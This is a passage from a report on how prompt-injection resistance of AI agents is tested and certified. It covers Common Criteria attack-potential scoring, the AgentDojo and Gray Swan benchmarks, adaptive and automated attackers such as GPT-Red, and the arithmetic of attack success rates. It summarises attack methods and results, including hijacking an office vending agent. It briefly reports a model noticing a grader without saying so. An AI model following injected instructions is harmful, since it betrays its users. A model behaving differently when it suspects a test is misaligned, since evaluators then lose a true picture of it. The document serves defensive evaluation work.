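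*Current certifications*, a list from Combitech, a company that runs such evaluations, includes the same two Kyocera printer models twice, both times at EAL2 with an added requirement for fixing flaws. One evaluation uses no Protection Profile and the other uses a profile for office printers. A buyer who saw only "EAL2" could not tell which set of requirements the evaluators had applied.

### A true certificate that told buyers little

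In October 2002 Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 at EAL4, a high level for an ordinary commercial product. The Security Target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency had written in 1999. That profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". It covers inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security and explicitly excludes determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers. It also assumes that any other system the computer communicates with is under the same management and security policy.

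In "Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation", Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist then at Johns Hopkins University, explained that under those assumptions the certificate offered little assurance to anyone who connected the computer to the internet, read email on it or installed software from developers they did not fully trust. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in several versions of Windows, including Windows 2000. The certificate was still accurate, because it did not cover attacks from hostile computers elsewhere on the internet.

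The evaluation was somewhat useful to an organisation with a closed network and cooperative staff, because the laboratory had checked that the system kept users out of each other's files. It did not cover what most buyers needed to know. The evaluation was narrow because it followed a Protection Profile, so sharing a profile does not prevent this problem and can make many products' claims comparable but equally unhelpful. An agent profile that assumed the user visits only trustworthy websites would have the same flaw.

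*Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, argues that language models raise a related difficulty, because traditional evaluation expects the same input to produce the same output and a language model does not guarantee this. To get an EAL2 certificate under the existing rules, the abstract proposes treating the model as a component outside the evaluated security functions and surrounding it with predictable "mediator" components.

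How useful the certificate is depends on what the mediator controls. If the mediator checks every outgoing payment and the evaluators confirm that nothing gets past it, the buyer learns that this check holds whatever an attacker does to the model. If the mediator only controls who may log in, the certificate can be accurate even though the evaluators have learned nothing about prompt injection. Both certificates would be labeled EAL2, so the buyer would have to read the Security Target to tell them apart.

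### Putting a number on the attacker's effort

Common Criteria also includes a rating of how hard an attack is, called *attack potential*. Evaluators who find a working attack score it on five factors and add up the points. A higher total means the attack demands more of the attacker, which is better for the vendor.

The values below come from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). ISO published a new edition in May (ISO, 2026). The final draft of that edition made the annex on vulnerability assessment, previously guidance, a binding part of the standard (ISO, 2025), so buyers should check which edition an evaluation used.

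| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to a fortnight; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
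| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, in which case the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

A developer shares "restricted" knowledge with partners under a confidentiality agreement. "Sensitive" knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few people have "critical" knowledge. The window of opportunity measures how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. It is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies, and "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than 100 copies.

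The total places the attack in one of five bands. If an attack in a given band works, the product can pass only the levels that assume a weaker attacker. The last column uses the standard packages.

| Total points | Effort the attack requires | Highest level the product can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL5 |
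| 25 or more | Beyond high | EAL7 |

The Common Criteria methodology gives the example of a system that protects accounts with a pass number of four to six different digits. If the user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. The system forbids the 14 that run straight up or down, such as 3456, which leaves 5,026. An attacker has to try half of those on average, or 2,513. Because the system locks after repeated failures, the attacker can make at most 60 guesses an hour, so finding the number takes about 42 hours on average.

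The example gives this attack a total of 1, but its own table appears to give 2, with 1 point for the elapsed time of 42 hours and 1 for the "easy" access that the example assumes. Strictly, 42 hours of guessing takes more than a day of access, which would make the window moderate and raise the total to 5. The product fails in every case because all three totals are far below 10, but a disagreement of this size would change the result for a product close to a boundary.

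The same table can score two invented attackers on a browser agent that anyone can buy. The novice copies injections from a public collection and pastes them into a web page. The specialist, an expert in attacking language models, spends a week writing a program that generates injections, tests them on the specialist's own account and improves the ones that nearly work. The last column adds a third attacker, who buys the specialist's finished program.

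| Factor | Novice | Specialist | Novice with the specialist's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One day: 0 | One week: 1 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **0, basic** | **11, enhanced-basic** | **4, basic** |

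If the novice succeeds, the agent fails at every level. If only the specialist succeeds, the agent could still earn an EAL2 or EAL3 certificate, even though the specialist broke it in a week.

The specialist's score depends heavily on judgement. An evaluator who considered the specialist proficient rather than expert would take off three points, giving 8, and the agent would fail. An evaluator who thought the vendor would notice the rehearsals and close the account might call the window moderate, which adds four points for a total of 15, and the agent could then reach EAL4. The same attack on the same product can therefore fall into three different bands, and the vendor benefits from the highest.

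### What has to change for agents

Automation is the biggest problem for this method. An attacker can substitute one factor for another, for example by using equipment to save time. Under the methodology, evaluators should consider the less demanding combination when rating exploitation. The methodology also states that other people may create attack tools and distribute them freely to users with little expertise. Automation only occasionally complicates the rating of most products, but it may be the normal case for agents, because attacks on them consist of text, which a language model can write and revise without supervision. Developers already use automated attackers in their own testing, such as Gray Swan's Shade and OpenAI's GPT-Red.

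As the last column of the table shows, the score falls from 11 to 4 once the specialist sells the program, and to 0 once someone posts it online for anyone to download, which makes it standard equipment. A correct rating could therefore be badly wrong within months, even if the agent has not changed. Any statement of effort should carry a date and name the tools that were on sale or free to download at that time. The abstract for ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a panel at the Rome conference, lists the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping.

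Elapsed time also becomes a poor measure of effort. An expert with specialised tools, public knowledge and unlimited access scores 10 points before time is counted. Only time can then raise the score, and the agent reaches the top band only if the attack takes the expert more than four months. But a thousand copies of an attack program running for eight hours do 8,000 hours of work, about four years for a person working full time, and this scores no points for time because it took less than a day. Hours of human work and money spent on computing would describe the effort better.

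Common Criteria also handles chance awkwardly. Evaluators record only whether an attack succeeded, and the points do not reflect how far it relied on an unlikely chance event, although evaluators may use this to justify a different rating. Nearly every attack on an agent depends partly on chance. Professional attackers had some successes against Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser, both with and without safeguards. If an expert needed a day and ordinary tools for any one of these, that attack would score 6 and the product would fail in both configurations. The score would not show a buyer that the success rate per attempt was 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A security claim therefore needs an attack success rate as well as an effort rating.

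Nothing in Common Criteria prevents a version for agents. The methodology says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies, and other groups have adapted them. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, separates the number of samples an attacker needs from the window of opportunity. A version for agents could similarly separate practice runs from live attempts.

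The European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) sets out skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that a scheme can plan the effort in advance. If testers gave every browser agent the same budget, a buyer could compare the resulting rates without converting effort into points. A statement of the budget might read: "One expert, 40 hours; Shade, version and date; $2,000 of computing; 5,000 practice runs on the tester's own account; 10 live attempts per scenario." A reader could still work out a Common Criteria rating from this statement, but could not recover the budget from a total of 11 points.

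If the attacker's budget is fixed, developers will learn what it is and may tune their defences to withstand exactly that much effort. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing results at several points, for example after 1, 10 and 100 live attempts, so that readers can see if a product fails just beyond the usual limit.

### Requirement sets for agents in late 2026

No certified Protection Profile for AI agents or language models appears to have existed by late 2026. In March, the Common Criteria Users Forum, whose members include many of the people who write profiles, sent the standard's ISO working group a letter listing its active technical groups (CCUF, 2026). The list included groups for networks, databases, biometrics, printers and other products but none for AI, although the letter gave AI as an example of an area where a new group might form. The agenda for the forum's September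 workshop set aside an hour for Common Criteria evaluations for AI (CCUF, 2026).

A buyer who searches for an "agent" profile may find the Common Criteria module for "Enterprise Agent Applications", but it covers conventional software agents, the programs that companies install on their computers to report to a central server. The module excludes consumer applications on the grounds that their market was not believed able to support the cost and time that evaluations have historically required. Many AI agents change more often than consumer applications do, so the same doubt applies to them.

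The closest proposal for a profile comes from Ilyes Azouani of CLR Labs, a French testing company. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular profile for systems based on machine learning. It relies on vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing of AI-specific assets, rather than focusing on attacks against the model itself. That would suit agents in one respect, since much of the harm an injection can do depends on the tools and permissions around the model. But a profile broad enough for every machine-learning system would still need a module specifying where an agent's attacker can place content and how many tries they get. The ICCC (2026) conference programme also includes a proposal for evaluating products that integrate AI, from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, and the testing company Serma.

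Azouani's profile takes its list of assets from *prEN 18282*, CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. The draft is meant to support the EU's AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027. It covers threats such as inputs an attacker has designed to make a model fail, and gives criteria for deciding whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability.

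Work on Common Criteria itself is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026) describes a study of whether the target of evaluation, a concept developed for products on the customer's premises, fits AI and cloud services. The group is also drafting ISO/IEC 25959, an attack-potential table for image recognition systems such as face recognition and video surveillance. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), an abstract by one of the ISO/IEC 25959 editors, also covers language models and agents, and suggests that later projects might try the ratings on a model product. ISO lists a third project, ISO/IEC 26160, which would give evaluators guidance on applying the existing assurance requirements to AI and possibly add a new class of functional requirements. The image recognition table will not transfer directly to agents,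 because it covers attackers who manipulate images rather than give instructions, but it would be the first official attempt to score attacks on a learned model.

US government work has mostly produced guidance to help organisations decide which precautions to take. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) concerns a Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of adopting AI. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) covers a related project that adapts security controls to AI systems, and includes a discussion of agents. Finland's transport and communications agency has published similar guidance in Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI Agents* (2026), which has a section on selecting a language model. A Protection Profile would instead specify what a product has to withstand, and from whom, which would make two vendors' claims comparable.

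Large buyers could do some of this work themselves by putting the same threat model and attacker budget in every request for bids. Vendors would then have to test against that attacker or leave the answer blank. The buyer's threat model and budget would need the scrutiny that the Windows profile's assumptions deserved, starting with whether the threat model assumes that strangers can write any of the content the agent will read.

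## Choosing the tests and the attackers

A threat model describes the attacker, but testers still have to decide what the agent will be doing when it is attacked and which attacks to use. Most start from a benchmark, a collection of tasks with rules for scoring the results. They can use a fixed set of prewritten attacks or an adaptive attacker, who changes the attacks to get past the defence. The choice matters because some defences that stopped nearly every prewritten attack failed more than 90% of the time against adaptive attackers.

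### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Meta's published result for its guardrails came from AgentDojo, a free public benchmark. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each contains invented data and a set of tools for the agent. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

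AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and each pair makes one scenario.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

To run a scenario, the tester's software puts the attack text somewhere an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and gives the agent the user task. When the agent finishes, one short program checks whether the attacker achieved their goal, for example by looking for the transfer in the bank's records, and another checks whether the agent did what the user wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred programs to a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

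An agent that does nothing can't do any harm, so the test also checks whether the agent completes the user's task. In 2024 the best models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. More capable models also tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones accepted the attacker's instructions but failed to carry them out. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's lack of ability.

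Two AgentDojo scores may come from different versions of the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, fixed bugs in the scenarios, as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes. CAISI also added injection tasks for running a hostile program, copying a user's files in bulk and sending phishing emails. A vendor that quotes an AgentDojo score should say which version it used.

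Attack success rates also depend on the mix of user tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. The vaguest requests tell the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on an online to-do list. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and no defences, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of scenarios with these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups with more precise requests. A vendor could lower its published attack success rate by testing only precise requests, so a claim should list the tasks or give a rate for each group.

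### Attacks collected in public competitions

AgentDojo comes with a handful of attacks that its developers wrote. Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

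The organisers selected 4,700 of these attacks for the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, with up to five for each combination of model and attacker's goal. At first, models broke their rules for 20% to 60% of the goals with one attack per goal, and most models did so for nearly all of the goals with ten. ART mixes direct and indirect injections, but in the competition 27.1% of indirect attempts succeeded, compared with 5.7% of direct ones. Someone buying an agent that reads strangers' emails would need the indirect result on its own.

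A later Gray Swan competition covered only indirect injection, in tool use, coding and computer use. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action and a language model scored the answer. AgentDojo does not require concealment, so an attack that makes the agent send money would count as a success there even if the agent's answer revealed the transfer, but it would not count in most of Gray Swan's scenarios.

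Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares models from different vendors on a newer benchmark that builds on this competition. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its developers chose because they worked on several of the models in the competition. The comparison table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
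|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5. Muse Spark had the best result of any other company's model, at 16.5% after 15 attempts. The two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, reached 30.4% and 43.9%, so a claim that named only "GPT-5.6" would be too vague.

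Anthropic tested its rivals' models through public endpoints, which may include safeguards that its own models lacked in this test. Any such safeguards would have helped the rivals, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead.

Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because participants in the competition had attacked that model, so some of the 1,130 attacks may have been built to beat it. The earlier competition shows how much an attack's origin matters. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

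Choosing attacks that transfer between models reduces the unfairness, but it makes the benchmark better at measuring weaknesses that models share than those found in only one model. An attack that exploits a weakness in only one model will rarely transfer, so the benchmark will tend to leave it out, even though a real attacker who had found it would use it.

The competitions' raw success rates are a poorer basis for comparison than the benchmarks. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they could choose how long to spend on each, and a few skilled people had a large effect on the results. The organisers found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it, which gives some support to the ranking, but they advise against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

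### Why fixed attacks make products look safer

In January 2025 CAISI reported how far testing with a fixed set of attacks can overstate an agent's security. It tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. This model was among the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded only 11% of the time.

CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks it was written for. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

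CAISI tested only one model, which is now old, so buyers can't use the jump from 11% to 81% to correct other products' scores. The jump does show that both figures can be true of the same unchanged agent. CAISI also found that repeating an attack made it more likely to succeed, and that the success rate varied widely with the kind of harm the attacker wanted.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran a similar test on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers let their attackers adapt to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. For two defences that change the text of the agent's prompt, the rate on AgentDojo went from as low as 1% to more than 95%. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, it went from 2%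 to 96%. PIGuard, a program that screens text for injections, stopped more attacks than the other detectors, but 71% still succeeded.

One of the detectors was PromptGuard, part of the Meta package that cut attacks on AgentDojo by 90%. Adaptive attacks beat PromptGuard more than 90% of the time. Meta's figure also depended on a second guardrail, AlignmentCheck, which was not in this test, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a buyer should not expect the 90% cut to hold against someone trying to get past PromptGuard.

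The attackers in this study had large computing budgets, and when attacking detectors they could see the detector's confidence score, which outsiders normally can't. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They used a different test procedure for each defence and warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable. PIGuard's 71% is therefore not good evidence that it is safer than MetaSecAlign.

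A much weaker attacker can expose the same problem. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo, a free program that uses a language model to improve AgentDojo's attacks. The model gets six rounds for each attacker's goal, and its only feedback is how often an attack worked. When the PIGuard defence was tested with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, none of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded, but 28% of AutoDojo's did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose only from 0% to 4.6%, so the size of the gap depends on the agent's model.

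The same study shows that a defence may contribute little to a good score on fixed attacks. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. A vendor could add a filter that does nothing, test it on that model and truthfully report that its product stopped 99.7% of attacks. Any claim about a defence therefore also needs to include the attack success rate without it.

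Some reported gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks partly reflect the choice of test cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low attack success rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under adaptive ones. But it measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases and, to save money, the adaptive attacks on only 40, picked because they were vulnerable. Some of the increase must come from this selection. A fair comparison uses the same cases and changes only the attacker.

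### Automated attackers and who owns them

Human experts are expensive, and they can't attack two products in exactly the same way, so developers increasingly use programs as attackers. One such program, Gray Swan's Shade, combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human testers. In Anthropic's tests, Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario.

Even within the Opus 5 card, Shade adapts more closely to the tested model in some tests than in others. For coding, Shade first improved its attacks against older models on 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then used it against newer models on the same 40. Training on the test scenarios helps the attacker, but nobody has measured whether this outweighs the disadvantage of training against older models. If Opus 4.8 was among those older models, Shade's attacks were better adapted to it than to Opus 5, which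 may explain some of the drop in the coding rate from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5.

For computer use, Shade improved its attacks directly on the 14 test scenarios. Against Opus 5 with thinking on and no safeguards, 0.54% of its attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If Anthropic had left that scenario out, the published rate would have been zero.

OpenAI trained its own attacker, GPT-Red, together with a group of defender models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. To test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios, OpenAI built a copy of Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. It found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%.

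That result does not settle whether programs are now better attackers than people, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts for either side. If the human figure comes from the original competition, the humans had less opportunity, since GPT-5.1 joined late and drew fewer attempts than the other models. Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite on a selected set of scenarios. Human contestants, as a group, succeeded in all of them, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. But that program was probably older and weaker than GPT-Red.

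GPT-Red has also worked outside a benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office and let it practise on a simulation. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three attack goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

Automated attackers create a new problem for comparison because most developers have their own. OpenAI has GPT-Red, Google has its own system, and Anthropic uses Shade. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes earlier automated red teaming of its browser agent. A 1% rate against GPT-Red may reflect a very different level of security from a 1% rate against Shade. No outsider can check, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, with good reason, since the model was trained to do harm.

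Developers may also train a product against the attacker that later tests it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.6, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of direct injections from GPT-Red, the attacker used in its training. In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol failed on 3.1% of single attempts. That benchmark used indirect injections, which are often harder to resist, so training against GPT-Red may explain only part of the sixtyfold difference. Still, a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would not have known that Sol failed much more often on another test.

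Training against a strong attacker still benefits customers, as long as the published score comes from a different attacker. But training on a narrow set of attacks can make a product more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers added attacks, mostly based on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

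### Saturation, leaked tests and suspicious models

Tests become saturated as models improve, and the small differences that remain between scores are mostly due to chance. ART broke nearly every model in mid-2025, but about a year later it was of little use for testing Claude models. Anthropic retired it because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. A vendor can still truthfully quote its score on a saturated test, so buyers should ask how other current products score on it. If they all score 99%, the test doesn't help buyers choose between them.

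Public tests can also end up in a model's training data. AgentDojo's scenarios and attacks have been online since 2024, so a newer model may have learned to recognise them, even if its developer did not intend this. Gray Swan tries to prevent this by keeping most of its attacks private. It released the software for its indirect-injection benchmark but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had succeeded against the open model Qwen and failed against every closed model.

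Keeping attacks private also makes comparisons less fair. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on openly available models so that it could fix the weaknesses. That is sensible for security, but it lets participants prepare for similar attacks in a way that smaller vendors can't. Gray Swan hopes to hold new competitions every quarter, and new scenarios would reduce this advantage. Vendors should still disclose in the claim whether they had access to earlier attacks from the same source.

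Models can also suspect that they are being tested. A simulated inbox with a dozen emails and an invented bank may not look much like a real one, and a model that notices could be more careful than it would be in real use. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, but does not know why. However, when Anthropic examined the model's internal workings, it found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader without mentioning it. These observations come from general tests of the model's behaviour, so they don't show how much suspicion affects injection rates.

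Making scenarios more realistic may unexpectedly lower the attack success rate. In the Gray Swan competition, the coding scenarios drew on transcripts of real coding agents, and attackers succeeded on 2.51% of attempts, compared with 4.82% in the tool-use scenarios. The organisers suggest that the real transcripts may have resembled the models' safety training more closely, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. A cleaner check would be to run the same attacks in a plain simulation and in a copy of the customer's own system, and report both rates.

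### Reporting a fixed test and an adaptive one

Results from a fixed attack set can be compared between products because each product faces the same attacks, but the set becomes outdated. An adaptive attacker is closer to what a product will face, but other testers can seldom reproduce it. Vendors should report results from both, using an adaptive attacker that has a stated budget and is available to other vendors.

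Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers can each reveal weaknesses that the other misses. If a product fails a fixed set, anyone can exploit it by copying an old attack, so the result is useful even if passing proves little. An adaptive attacker can miss easy successes. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo sometimes did worse than AgentDojo's standard attack against weak defences, because they required it to write something different from its starting attacks. A vendor that published only the AutoDojo rate for such a product would make it look safer than it is.

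AutoDojo is a plausible first choice for a shared attacker because it is free and needs no access to a product's internals. A vendor could report "AutoDojo, version and date; named language model as the attacker; six rounds per goal" beside its result on the current Gray Swan benchmark. But AutoDojo runs on simulated tasks, and its developers used it mostly against small or older models, so it may find few successful attacks against the best current products.

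A more basic objection is that the program's name doesn't fix how strong the attacker is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that results depended heavily on the language model that wrote the attacks. Stronger models wrote better ones, and models with safety training sometimes refused to write any. The method also mattered, with one automated method succeeding 45.2% of the time against the small open model Qwen3-4B and another 24.1%. A vendor could get a low attack success rate by choosing a weak attacker or one that keeps refusing.

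An automated attack run can also fail without showing that the defence is secure. *RAISED* (2026) tried an existing automated attacker, but against most combinations of model and defence it found no successful attack to learn from. The paper does not present this as evidence of security and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Other vendors might be tempted to report the same result as a zero success rate for attackers.

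Testers could deal with both problems by also running each attacker on a shared reference agent with known weaknesses. Suppose one vendor's attacker beats the reference agent 30% of the time and the vendor's own product 3% of the time, while a second vendor's attacker gets 10% and 2%. The second product has the lower rate, but it faced a weaker attacker, so the buyer can't yet say which product is safer. Multiplying the 2% by three wouldn't fix this, because a stronger attacker may gain more against one product than another. The second vendor should strengthen its attacker until it does about as well on the reference agent as the first vendor's did, then repeat the test on its product.

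Some security researchers will object that vendors will soon train against a public attacker. Nasr and colleagues say that their automated attacks should not become a target for defences. The risk is real, and it is the main reason to keep a second attacker hidden from vendors. An independent laboratory could run it. If an agent did much better against the public attacker than the hidden one, that would suggest the vendor had prepared for the public one. The laboratory could also hold attackers too dangerous to publish, although OpenAI would have to be willing to lend one like GPT-Red.

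The same limit on attempts may not test two products equally hard either. Damianakis and Psounis compared their own attacker, AutoPI, with three others. Including training, one attempt took 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time for AutoPI and between 2.9 and 14.5 seconds for the others. A limit of 100 attempts would therefore allow one attacker about 24 times as much computing as another. Using the same attacker for every product mostly removes this problem. Otherwise, the claim should state the computing time as well as the number of attempts.

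Attackers with the same budget can also use it very differently. Many find one trick that works and keep repeating it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of another attacker, ASPIRE, in which a search that stuck to what had worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that kept trying new things succeeded 40.0% of the time but found 81. They also cite a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an attacker free to choose its methods got through in 40% of scenarios after 150 attempts. An attacker limited to a single method got through in 64%, so the first evidently didn't make full use of that method.

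They propose publishing coverage, the share of known attack types that worked at least once, alongside the success rate. On AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, AutoPI succeeded at least once with more than 90% of the attack types on its list, and none of the other attackers exceeded 65%. The comparison favours AutoPI because it uses the same list to plan its attacks. For a security claim, a list of the types the attacker tried, including those that failed, would be more useful than coverage. Without that list, a vendor that tested two types of attack and stopped both would look the same as one that tested thirty and stopped them all.

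Human testers still belong in the process because they can find attacks that a program misses. Ma and colleagues object that tests involving people are neither reproducible nor scalable, and they are right when the goal is to compare vendors. A vendor can report human results separately, with the number of testers, their hours and their pay. If an expert breaks the product in an afternoon, the buyer learns something important, even if no other tester could reproduce the session exactly.

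## Computing an attack success rate and its uncertainty

Two testers can run the same attacks on the same product and publish different attack success rates, because there are several ways to count successes. Chance also affects the result, often by more than readers would expect from the number of attempts. A claim therefore has to include the counts behind its rate and the arithmetic used.

### What a rate estimates

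A test covers at most a few thousand attacks, but a buyer wants to know about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity that testers can't observe directly, much as a poll of 1,000 people estimates how a country will vote. That quantity depends on three choices: the success criteria (which outcomes count), the distribution of goals (what attackers want and how often), and the conditions (the attacker's knowledge, resources and method).

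Comparing two rates is sound if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. In the paper's medical example, researchers who compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one could not tell which drug was better, however many patients they enrolled, because the two quantities differ.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in research on jailbreaks. One study reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an older method. The new method sampled eight responses under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The older method got a single response per request. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the new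 method's lead could have come from making more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how often repetition alone succeeds. An earlier evaluation had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, and the best of them had succeeded on 88% of requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. The researchers sent that model the same 160 requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak, using a setting that made its responses vary widely. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the other methods had scored below 60%. Anyone who reports a new attack on an agent should check that it beats repeating an old one the same number of times.

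Test cases can also distort a rate. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten about political activities, the researchers judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if answered, seven to be borderline and two to be harmless. A model could therefore score badly on those ten by answering harmless or borderline requests. Tests of agents can have the same flaw. CAISI averaged results over five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger an innocuous email to running a malicious program, and recommended also reporting each task separately.

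Comparisons between surfaces need the same caution. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in the browser than in coding, but it faced different attackers there. The browser may be the weaker surface, or its test may have been harder.

### Counting attempts or scenarios

An attack success rate can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, with thinking on and no safeguards, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and 62.8% of scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario. The per-attempt rate is more relevant when an attacker gets one chance at each victim, and the per-scenario rate is more relevant when the attacker can keep trying.

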